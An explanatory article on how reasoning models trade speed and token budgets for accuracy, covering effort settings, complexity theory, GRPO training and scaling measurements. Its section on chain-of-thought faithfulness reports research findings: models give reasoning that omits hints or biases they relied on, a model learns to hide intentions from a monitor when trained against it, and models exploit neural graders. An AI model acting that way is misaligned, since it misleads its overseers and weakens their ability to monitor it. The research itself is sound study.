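# How reasoning models spend speed to get better answers

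## What reasoning models do and what is meant by speed

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before answering. This takes time and costs money, but the model gets more answers right, most clearly in mathematics, programming and science. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the first widely known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Two years later, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) all sell models that let the user choose how much working to pay for. The practice bears on an older philosophical question about whether running a mind faster makes it better, or only quicker.

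### How a model writes, and what a chain of thought adds

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, given the text so far. The software picks one of the likelier tokens and adds it to the end of the text, and the model then repeats the calculation on the longer text. A reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 rounds, which have to run in order because each one needs the token from the round before.

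A model that answers at once runs no more rounds of computation before starting its answer to a hard question than to an easy one. AI Central's *The Thinking Dial* illustrates this with older models, which put as much work into naming the capital of France as into a graduate-level physics problem. A model can do more work before answering if it writes a chain of thought, the intermediate text that precedes its final answer. When asked for 17 × 24, a model that answers at once must immediately produce the first digit of 408. A model with a chain of thought can first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add the two numbers it has written.

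Ordinary language models will often write such steps if the user asks for them. Developers train a reasoning model, usually by reinforcement learning, to produce long chains of thought without being asked. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, defines the term more loosely, as any model that outputs an intermediate reasoning trace, and he cautions readers against expecting such a model to literally reason as people do. The companies that build these models call writing the extra tokens "thinking".

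OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one response, depending on the problem. Customers do not see the raw text, though they can ask for a summary. OpenAI bills these hidden tokens as output, and so does Anthropic, according to its *Steering thinking*. In a sample usage record from the OpenAI guide, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens. In Anthropic's sample, 312 of 348 are. These samples are illustrations, not measurements, but in both of them the visible answer is a small part of the billed output.

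OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, gives an early measure of what the extra text can do. On the 2024 AIME, a fifteen-problem exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 1.8 problems on average and o1 solved 11.1. The comparison does not isolate the effect of thinking for longer, because o1 had also gone through training that GPT-4o had not. The computation used to answer a question, as opposed to training the model, is called inference-time compute or test-time compute. In the recent textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) observe that the field, long focused on what a model learns in training, now gives a growing role to what happens when somebody queries it.

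### From o1 to effort settings

Before o1, users already got better answers from language models by adding the phrase "let's think step by step", and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* describes o1 as applying the same idea in both training and use. On the day o1 was released, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that it thinks for seconds but that the company wanted later versions to think for "hours, days, even weeks" (*o1*, LifeArchitect.ai, 2024). About four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and, according to Raschka, details of how to train such a model. At first customers had to choose between a thinking model and a quick one. In February 2025 Anthropic combined the two in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which let developers set a thinking budget in tokens. According to AI Central, OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted questions automatically into quick and slow in mid-2025, GPT-5.2 offered five levels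 of reasoning that December, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro offered three in February 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to roll out in September 2026, has five levels, from `low` to `max`, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

This kind of control is called an effort setting. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Effort* describes five levels for the current Claude models: `low`, `medium`, `high`, `xhigh` and `max`. The setting influences every token the model writes, including the final answer and requests to outside tools such as a search engine, but it does not fix the number of tokens. At `low`, a Claude model still thinks about a sufficiently hard problem, but less than it would at a higher level. AI Central suggests that a query that takes 200 milliseconds at low effort might take 30 seconds or more at the maximum.

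The same level name can mean different amounts of thinking in different models. Anthropic warns that a given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of thinking as it did on Claude Sonnet 5, so token counts are a better basis for comparing models than level names. Anthropic also does not recommend the highest level by default. It writes that Claude Fable 5.2 achieves most of the gain in capability at `high`, and that `max` is slower and more expensive than `xhigh`, often with little improvement.

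### Serial speed, throughput and latency

A fast model may mean one with a fast single chain, a fast machine as a whole, or a short wait for the user. Serial speed is the number of tokens per second within a single chain, where each token waits for the one before it. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) introduced a service in August 2026 that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware. That is up to 14 times the standard rate, so the standard rate must be near 50. The model is the same, so customers get the same quality of answer sooner. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI запускает новый тарифный план за 500 долларов* reports that the Ultrafast version of GPT-6 Astra runs at 300 tokens a second, an eightfold gain, which implies a standard rate a little under 40.

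Throughput is tokens per second summed over all the chains a machine runs at once. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño Benchmark Promises Faster, Cheaper AI* explains that writing a response token by token relies heavily on memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch stored data. To write a token, the chip has to fetch the numbers that make up the model, and one fetch can serve many customers' chains together. An operator who runs more chains at once on a machine raises its throughput, but each chain's serial speed tends to fall.

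Suppose a machine runs 100 chains at 50 tokens a second each, for a throughput of 5,000 tokens a second. If the operator gives the whole machine to one customer, that customer's chain might run at 700 tokens a second, but the machine's throughput also falls to 700. That single-chain speed is realistic, since SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip industry, reports over 700 tokens a second for a lone user of DeepSeek R1 on Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI designed. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* treats tokens per user and throughput per kilowatt as separate measures. Throughput largely determines what it costs an operator to serve many users, but it doesn't help a person with one hard problem and one line of thought to follow, because running a hundred chains side by side doesn't make any one of them finish earlier.

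Latency is the time from asking a question to receiving the final answer, and it depends on the length of the chain as much as on its speed. A model that writes 750 tokens a second and thinks for 100,000 tokens takes more than two minutes to answer, while one that writes 50 tokens a second and replies at once with 300 tokens takes six seconds. Dividing up the work can also cut latency without changing serial speed. GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultra setting, according to Raschka, uses about as much effort as Max but speeds up the work with four subagents, which are helpers that run at the same time.

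### Time, cost and accuracy

Three relations connect these quantities:

- time = tokens / serial speed
- cost = tokens × price per token
- accuracy = f(tokens), where f is some rising function

The number of tokens appears in all three relations, serial speed only in the first, and price only in the second. An effort setting changes the number of tokens. OpenAI charges the same prices at all reasoning levels unless it notes otherwise, so a higher setting raises the bill by making the chain longer. Accuracy is the share of problems of some kind that the model gets right or, for a single problem, the chance of a right answer. The relation for accuracy is the least certain of the three, because f differs between models and between kinds of problem, and it may level off well before the budget runs out.

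The first two relations also omit the time and cost of reading the prompt, which the model must do before it writes anything. Customers pay less per token for this input than for output. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The relations also omit time spent waiting for tools, which can matter more. A model that writes a program may run it, look at the result and think again, and running the model on a faster chip doesn't shorten a test that takes ten minutes. In long jobs of this kind, some of the earlier thinking may remain in the text that the model reads at each step, and Anthropic then charges for it again as input.

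Suppose a model writes 200,000 tokens on a problem, at 100 tokens a second and $20 per million tokens. This takes 200,000 / 100 = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, and costs 0.2 × $20 = $4. Now suppose a new chip runs the same model ten times faster at the same price per token.

| | Tokens | Tokens per second | Time | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original chip | 200,000 | 100 | 33 min | $4 |
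| Faster chip, speed kept | 200,000 | 1,000 | 3.3 min | $4 |
| Faster chip, speed spent on thinking | 2,000,000 | 1,000 | 33 min | $40 |

A user who keeps the speed gets the same answer half an hour earlier, while one who spends it waits as long as before and gets an answer with ten times as much thinking behind it, for ten times the money. An intermediate choice of a million tokens would take about 17 minutes and cost $20. Whether spending the additional $36 improves the answer depends entirely on f. The new chip makes less difference to both choices when the model uses tools. If the problem also involves ten minutes of waiting for programs to run, the user who keeps the speed waits 13 minutes instead of 43, a gain of a little over three times instead of ten.

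The example's prices are close to those on the market. OpenAI's *Fast mode* implies a standard rate of $20 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, a promotional price that OpenAI promised to keep until at least 21 November 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* gives $10 for the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. The example is generous in assuming that the faster chip costs no more per token. Fast mode, a paid option for GPT-5.6 Sol, is up to 2.5 times faster than the standard service, according to OpenAI, at twice the price per token. At 2.5 times the original 100 tokens a second, the 200,000 tokens arrive in about 13 minutes for $8, and a user who fills the original 33 minutes gets 500,000 tokens for $20. OpenAI also halves the price of GPT-6 Astra in its Batch service, which suits work that can wait.

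Length is also limited. GPT-6 Astra can write at most 128,000 tokens in one response and take account of 1,050,000 at a time, so a chain of 2 million tokens would not fit. The job would have to run as a series of requests, with the model working from part or a summary of its earlier writing. Token counts this large are still in ordinary use. Anthropic suggests its `xhigh` level for coding and similar tasks that run for over 30 minutes on token budgets in the millions.

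### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a machine might surpass the human mind. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter.

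If accuracy rises with the number of tokens, a chip that runs the same model ten times faster can give its user an answer that the old chip would not have reached in the same half hour. It is debatable whether this is a gain in quality, because the old chip would have written the same 2 million tokens in about five and a half hours, also for $40, so the new one could be said to have saved only time. The question is whether the makers and users of reasoning models are now turning a machine's speed into quality of thought and, if so, whether Bostrom's speed and quality superintelligence remain two different things.

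## Why a longer chain of thought can give a better answer

Almost all current language models are transformers, and a transformer does a fixed number of sequential steps for each token it writes. It turns every token into a list of numbers and passes the list up a stack of layers. Each layer first collects information from earlier tokens, a step called attention, and then transforms the result with a small network. The top layer produces the probabilities for the next token. The number of steps is fixed because the designers choose the number of layers before training.

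Each layer of the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, so the model does a lot of work at once but few steps in sequence. Suppose a model has 60 layers and a problem takes 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before. Unless there is a shortcut, the model runs out of layers before it finishes. But if it writes down an intermediate result, that token goes back into the first layer, and the model has another 60 layers to build on it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero.

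### What the theorems prove

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input, n. The class P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which means in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. The number of gates in these circuits may grow polynomially with n, but the longest path from input to output must not grow. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority (whether more than half of the inputs are 1). These circuits can still multiply and divide long numbers.

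Earlier work had shown that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in TC0. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines which problems a transformer can solve if it first writes intermediate tokens.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most the problems that need very little memory (the class L) |
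| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise, among other problems |
| Polynomially many | Exactly the problems in P |

For an input of 1,000 symbols, log n is about 10. Merrill and Sabharwal don't know of any concrete problem that such a short chain would help solve.

The proof that a transformer can solve every problem in P with polynomially many tokens has it imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records what the machine did at one step: the state it entered, the symbols it wrote and the directions it moved. To take the next step, the transformer looks back through these records and works out which symbol is at the current position on the tape. A machine that runs for t steps therefore needs about t tokens. Polynomially many tokens cannot take the transformer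 beyond P, because an ordinary computer can simulate its whole run in roughly n² + t² steps, where n is the length of the input.

The construction assumes a somewhat idealised transformer. The number of digits used in its arithmetic can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. Each attention unit attends equally to some tokens and ignores the rest, and the transformer's masking and normalisation differ slightly from common practice. The upper limits in the table also hold for transformers with ordinary attention, masking and normalisation.

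Li and colleagues reach a similar result from assumptions closer to real hardware, where every operation rounds its result to a fixed number of bits. Under these assumptions, a transformer of fixed depth that answers immediately can't tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of 1s. If it can write T tokens first, it can compute whatever a circuit of T gates computes. For each gate, it looks up the two earlier values the gate needs and writes the gate's output as one token. With polynomially many tokens, it can therefore solve every problem in P and some outside it. The result is weaker in one respect, because it allows a different transformer for every input length.

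Merrill and Sabharwal's comparison depends on the unproven conjecture that TC0 is smaller than P, which most complexity theorists believe. Li and colleagues' result for fixed rounding does not need the conjecture. Later work has not changed the general picture. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reviews the field and finds that essentially all known results put transformers without a chain of thought inside TC0. A transformer with no limit on the length of its chain can simulate any Turing machine.

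If a problem lies outside TC0, any fixed number of layers fails once the input is long enough, but the theorems don't specify how long that is for a particular model. Models can also add sequential steps without writing text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before writing anything. With as many rounds as a chain has steps, they can do every deterministic computation that the chain can. But a model that works through text gets its sequential steps by writing tokens one after another, so its serial speed determines how many it can write in an hour.

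### Composing permutations of five objects

The standard example starts with five objects in a row and a long list of instructions for rearranging them. Each instruction is a permutation, and the task is to find the final order. The list might begin like this:

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| Swap places 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Move the last object to the front | E B A C D |
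| Swap places 3 and 5 | E B D C A |
| Reverse the first three | D B E C A |

A model that answers immediately has to produce the final order without writing the right-hand column. The order of the instructions matters, because moving the last object to the front and then swapping places 1 and 2 turns A B C D E into A E B C D, while swapping first gives E B A C D. But the model can still merge neighbouring instructions into pairs, merge the pairs into fours and so on, doing all the merges at each level in parallel. That reduces 1,000 sequential steps to 10, and a million to 20.

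The number of levels still grows with the length of the list, but the number of layers is fixed. Barrington proved in 1986 that this problem is as hard as any in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. Li and colleagues conclude that, if TC0 is smaller than NC1, no transformer of fixed depth can solve it for lists of every length without a chain of thought.

A model that writes the right-hand column needs only the current order and the next instruction at each step. There are 120 possible orders and 120 possible instructions, so a table of 14,400 entries covers every possible step. A list of 1,000 instructions takes 1,000 of these steps, but the steps don't get harder as the list goes on.

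The example is less decisive for large models than it looks. If each merging level took a layer or two, 60 layers would be enough for lists far longer than anyone would type in. A large model that fails on a list of 50 would therefore be failing because it hasn't learned the merging procedure, which is harder to find than the plain one, and not because it has too few layers. For some other problems in P, such as computing the output of an arbitrary circuit, nobody knows a comparable shortcut.

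Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the permutation task. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models that wrote out the intermediate orders solved the task well. Those models had also seen more information in training, so to check whether that explained the difference, Li and colleagues trained another group to predict the intermediate orders without writing them out before answering. This group did much worse than the models that wrote the steps. On addition modulo 7, which a machine can do in parallel, shallow models of the same kind could handle lists of moderate length without writing any steps, though writing them still helped.

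### What a chain contains when there is no recipe

The permutation task comes with a procedure, which is to apply the next instruction. For a competition problem, the model has to find a procedure as well as follow it. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the company trained its reasoning model, includes a sample chain for a problem about the smallest value of a sum of square roots. The model reduces the problem to finding a positive whole number n for which n⁴ + 289 is a perfect square, then rechecks the reduction because the result looks too simple. Calling the square m² gives (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289, which leaves two cases, 17 × 17 and 1 × 289. The model rejects 17 × 17, which would make n zero, and gets n = 12 from 1 × 289. Finally, it substitutes 12 for n and confirms that 20,736 + 289 = 145².

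Checking an answer often takes much less work than finding one, as the last line of that chain illustrates. A model that answers at once also has to rely on a single approach, while a model with a chain of thought can try another if the first fails, losing only the tokens it used. It cannot delete the failed attempt, but it can write that the attempt failed and take that into account in everything it writes afterwards.

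### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning changes a model by trial and reward. When the rewards are verifiable, a program can decide whether an answer is right, without a person or another model to judge it. DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, from a base model that had not first gone through fine-tuning on worked examples. Each training step went as follows:

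1. The model received 32 questions and wrote 16 responses to each, 512 in all. The instructions asked for the reasoning first, in a marked section, and then the answer.
2. A checker graded the responses. In mathematics it compared the final answer with a reference answer, and in programming it ran the code against a set of tests. A correct mathematical answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, and keeping to the format earned a further reward.
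3. The algorithm compared each response with the other responses to the same question: advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. It then adjusted the model to make the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average responses less likely. A limit on the size of the change, and a penalty for moving far from a reference version of the model, kept the training stable.

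The algorithm is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) because it compares responses within a group. If 4 of the 16 responses are correct and all keep to the format, the mean accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one response is correct, its advantage is about +3.87. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing about how to answer that question. GRPO therefore needs problems that the model already solves some of the time.

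*RL in Name Only* (2025) points out that the checker looks only at the solution, and that all correct responses to a question share the same advantage, whatever their reasoning. A useless remark in a successful chain is therefore reinforced as much as the decisive step. Training favors useful steps only over many samples, because they appear in correct responses more often than useless ones do. According to Raschka, DeepSeek also tried to use the intermediate text as a training signal but found that it did not help. The company left mathematical proofs out of the training data because a program cannot easily check them. It also avoided using another neural network to grade reasoning tasks, since it had found that models learn to exploit such graders in long training runs.

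Over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million responses, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek started R1's training with thousands of examples in a more readable style. It then applied reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language, though this reward slightly lowered performance. Next, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning problems, and ran a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

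### Why chains grow longer in training

R1-Zero's responses became steadily longer during training, although the model was not rewarded for length. According to DeepSeek, the model learned to think for longer because this solved more problems. On a hard question, a response that checks its work and tries a second route is more likely to be correct than one that stops at the first result, so training reinforces these habits, which make responses longer. At one stage, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in the model's responses. After step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped, which suggests that the old limit had been cutting off useful work.

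The base model may already have learned these habits during its initial training. DeepSeek acknowledges that the data for that training contained a substantial amount of reasoning, and that the web pages in it included many answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning could then select the more successful approaches from those the model already used occasionally.

Some of the lengthening may also be a side effect of how GRPO, in its usual form, averages over the tokens of each response. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, training lowers the probability of each of its tokens ten times as strongly when it has 1,000 tokens as when it has 10,000. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes Liu and colleagues' finding that correct responses therefore train the model to write less and wrong ones train it to write more. In a small example from *R²PO*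 (2026), on 100 school mathematics problems, the average wrong answer grew from 281 to 295 tokens over 100 steps of GRPO, while correct answers stayed at 212.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which two training runs of the same model differed only in the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. Responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under a related algorithm, GSPO. Chains that lengthen during training therefore don't by themselves show that the model is reasoning better.

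GRPO does not always lengthen chains either. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), which concerns questions about sound recordings, responses under ordinary GRPO shrank almost to nothing as the model learned to answer without reasoning. With a reward that favoured reasoning but did not penalise length, responses grew out of control without a matching gain in correctness. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), which based rewards on the probability the model assigns to a reference answer, chains fell to about 10 tokens and stayed there on tasks without a checkable answer. DeepSeek's explanation is still plausible for mathematics and programming, where intermediate steps often decide whether the answer is right, but it does not apply to every task.

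### Whether the written text does the work

A proof that some transformer can carry out a computation does not show that training will find that transformer, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out. Their upper limits apply to every trained model, but their constructions show only that suitable weights exist. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the small transformers learned to use written steps, but the researchers had given them correct steps to imitate. R1-Zero is better evidence that a model can learn useful steps from rewards alone, at least where a program can check the answers.

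A longer chain of thought might help regardless of what it says, because it gives the model more positions at which to compute. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested this by replacing the chain with rows of dots and found no benefit. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that transformers can learn to use dots in place of a chain on two hard algorithmic tasks, but only with dense and specific training.

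Large models now benefit from such filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) placed dots, numbers or letters between a question and its answer. One task was to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and another was to solve a short system of equations.

| Model and task | Accuracy without filler | Accuracy with filler |
|---|---:|---:|
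| DeepSeek V3, one fact plus a number | 54% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3, sum of two facts | 21% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3, system of equations | 31% | 61% |
| Kimi K2, system of equations | 18% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5, system of equations | 31% | 46% |

For this test, the experimenters suppressed the chain of thought that Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, usually produces. Adding filler after the question improved its results, but the gains leveled off and then declined when the filler became very long. Filler before the question did not help. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on one task but not on addition.

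Brauer and colleagues also examined the models' internal states at the dots and found the two facts and, just before the answer, their sum. When they copied these states from one question into another, the models became much more likely to give the first question's answer to the second, so the models were using these states.

These results are consistent with the theorems. A dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer. Dots let the model do more computation in parallel, but they don't add sequential steps. Brauer and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. When the model solves a system of equations with filler, the intermediate values appear in the same order of layers as when it answers immediately, but they are spread over more positions. With a written chain, each value appears just before the model writes it down. Filler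 can therefore account for part of the benefit of a chain, but it can't replace written results when a computation needs more sequential steps than the model's layers provide.

Even a chain of thought that improves an answer may not accurately explain why the model gave it. Brauer and colleagues review several experiments on this. Turpin and colleagues biased the examples in a prompt, and models gave plausible reasoning that never mentioned the bias. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found that models also rationalise answers after the fact on realistic questions with no planted bias. Chen and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models hints in the prompt. When models relied on a hint, their chains mentioned it less than 20% of the time in many settings, though the rate was substantially higher in others. DeepSeek writes that the vivid, first-person style of R1's chains mainly reflects its engineers'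 choices and may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

Emmons and colleagues reply that a monitor can be useful even if the chain is not a complete explanation. They find that when a task is too hard to do without a chain, models struggle to hide what they are doing from someone reading it, unless they get considerable help. This fits the computational account, because a model can use a hinted answer without writing any steps and can easily leave the hint out. But if a problem needs more sequential steps than the model has layers, the intermediate results have to pass through the text in some form. A reader may still not recognise that form. Baker and colleagues found that heavy training against a monitor can teach a model to hide its intentions in reasoning that the monitor accepts.

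## How much accuracy longer thinking buys, and where it stops

A scaling curve plots a model's accuracy against the inference-time compute it spends, which researchers usually count in tokens. The token axis is usually logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplies the number of tokens by the same factor, as from 1,000 to 10,000 to 100,000. Over part of this axis, many measured curves are close to a straight line, which means that

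accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Here b is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in tokens adds. If b is 10 and a model gets 40% of problems right with 10,000 tokens, it gets 50% right with 100,000 and 60% with a million. The first 10-point gain takes 90,000 extra tokens, and the second takes 900,000. Doubling the tokens adds about 3 points from any starting count, because log₁₀(2) is about 0.3. On a linear axis, the same curve would rise steeply at the left edge and then look almost flat.

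A curve takes this shape when the problems in a test differ widely in how much work they need. If as many problems need between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens as need between 100,000 and a million, each tenfold increase adds the same number of solved problems. The line must eventually flatten, because accuracy cannot pass 100% and often stops well short of it.

OpenAI's 2024 announcement of o1, which showed a roughly straight line for the AIME, made such curves widely known. In 2025 Muennighoff and colleagues used a simple method to move their model s1 along its curve. According to *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026), the software adds the word "Wait" whenever the model would otherwise stop early, and it ends the thinking once the budget runs out. Such experiments typically stopped at about 8,000 tokens, while recent ones allow a thousand times as many.

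### The UK AI Security Institute's measurements

The main evidence comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks. The newest of these models dates from March 2026. Each model attempted every task five times without feedback and five times with it, on budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. The researchers also reused two earlier sets of cybersecurity runs, which had budgets of 50 and 100 million tokens and included some different models.

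A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In runs without feedback, the software confirmed only that it had saved each answer. In runs with feedback, it reported whether each answer was right, and the run ended at the first fully correct one. A run also ended when the budget ran out or the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

Each run consisted of multiple calls to the model, with at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. Once the accumulated text passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older parts with a summary. The budget also counts what the model reads, so a run of 10 million tokens contains far less than 10 million tokens of thinking. The study therefore measures the benefit of working on a problem for longer, with tools on three of the five benchmarks, rather than the benefit of a longer single chain of thought.

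| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 | 1.0 |
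| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 | 0.1 |

The gains are averages over the six models and both feedback conditions. For Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues estimated the usual budget from time or turn limits, and the table gives the upper end of their range. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets. Terminal-Bench appears to benefit little in the fourth column mainly because the study gave it only 1.4 times the usual budget. Scores on HealthBench rose by almost nothing even with 625 times the usual budget.

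The two large gains are uncertain. McFadyen and colleagues give a spread of ±11.0 points for FrontierMath and ±10.4 for Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath sample has only 12 problems, so each problem is worth 8.3 points and the average gain is less than one and a half problems.

The scoring also flatters the curves. A run counts as solved from the moment the model first submits a correct answer, even if it later submits wrong ones:

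accuracy at t tokens = share of runs with at least one correct submission within t tokens

A curve defined this way cannot fall, so it would not show a model replacing a right answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues instead scored the runs without feedback by the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro.

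Counting any correct submission is reasonable when a user has a reliable checker, such as a formal proof system. Without one, the user still has to pick the right answer from those submitted. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain beyond the usual budget was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. The smaller gain is closer to what a user without an answer key could hope for, though it is still a generous estimate. On FrontierMath, feedback made little difference, with gains of 11.9 and 11.4 points.

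### Where the curves level off

To decide whether a curve has reached a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues calculate its slope over the last doubling of the budget, where the cap is the largest budget allowed:

slope = (accuracy at the cap − accuracy at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

The slope is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If accuracy rises from 60% at 5 million tokens to 61.5% at 10 million, the slope is 1.5 / log₁₀ 2, or about 5. McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below 1 as a plateau, which means a gain of less than 0.3 points over the last doubling.

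That threshold is low for tests of this size. Each Terminal-Bench curve covers 430 runs, and it counts as still rising if at least two of them first succeed in the second half of the budget. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per curve, one is enough.

By this measure, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models that attempted a set of 71 hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than their successors, most of which kept improving to larger budgets.

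A plateau can mean that a model has failed or that it has little left to gain. In The Last Ones, a simulated network attack in 32 steps, the oldest of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped improving at a low level within 100 million tokens. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, also levelled off within 100 million tokens, but at a high level.

Many runs levelled off because the model stopped producing new answers. Without feedback, 94% of FrontierMath runs and 98% of Humanity's Last Exam runs ended before the budget ran out because the model kept repeating an answer. On Terminal-Bench, about a third of runs without feedback used the whole budget. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the plateaus might move if the set-up pushed models to try new approaches.

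### Reach, efficiency and reliability

Newer models are generally more accurate at large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues split this progress into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two independent runs. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs for the tasks within its reach, and reliability is the share of runs in which it solves them.

Reach improved with newer models on all six benchmarks in this analysis. On the hacking challenges, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, the improvement came mostly on the harder tasks. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four benchmarks but showed no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models take on harder tasks, which could hide a gain in efficiency, but the general pattern was the same when the researchers compared only tasks that every model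 could solve.

A more efficient model works much like a faster one, because it gets the same answers with fewer tokens. A model with greater reach also finds answers that older models did not reliably find within budgets of millions of tokens. Most of the progress in this study was in reach and reliability, so the newer models did more than produce the same answers faster.

### Problem difficulty and the size of the gain

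Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, compared how much models think about a problem with how hard people find it. They used 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's college entrance exam and the share of examinees who got each one wrong. With thinking turned on, models wrote about 102 more tokens for each additional percentage point of examinees who missed a problem. A problem that 80% of examinees missed therefore took about 6,000 more tokens than one that 20% missed.

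Accuracy rose more slowly than the number of tokens. The gain was largest on moderately difficult problems and smaller on the hardest ones. Thinking can raise accuracy only on problems the model would otherwise fail. The model fails fewer of the easy problems to begin with, and it often fails the hardest ones even with thinking. Of the 23 problems that at least 93% of examinees missed, the open model Qwen3-VL-32B solved none without thinking and six with it.

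The overall gains in Park and colleagues' study are very large. GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 8.8% to 93.2% when it used an average of 6,587 tokens instead of 13. But the baseline model has to answer immediately, so the comparison mostly shows the value of having any chain of thought, and is weaker evidence about making a long one longer. For some model families, the thinking version had also been trained differently.

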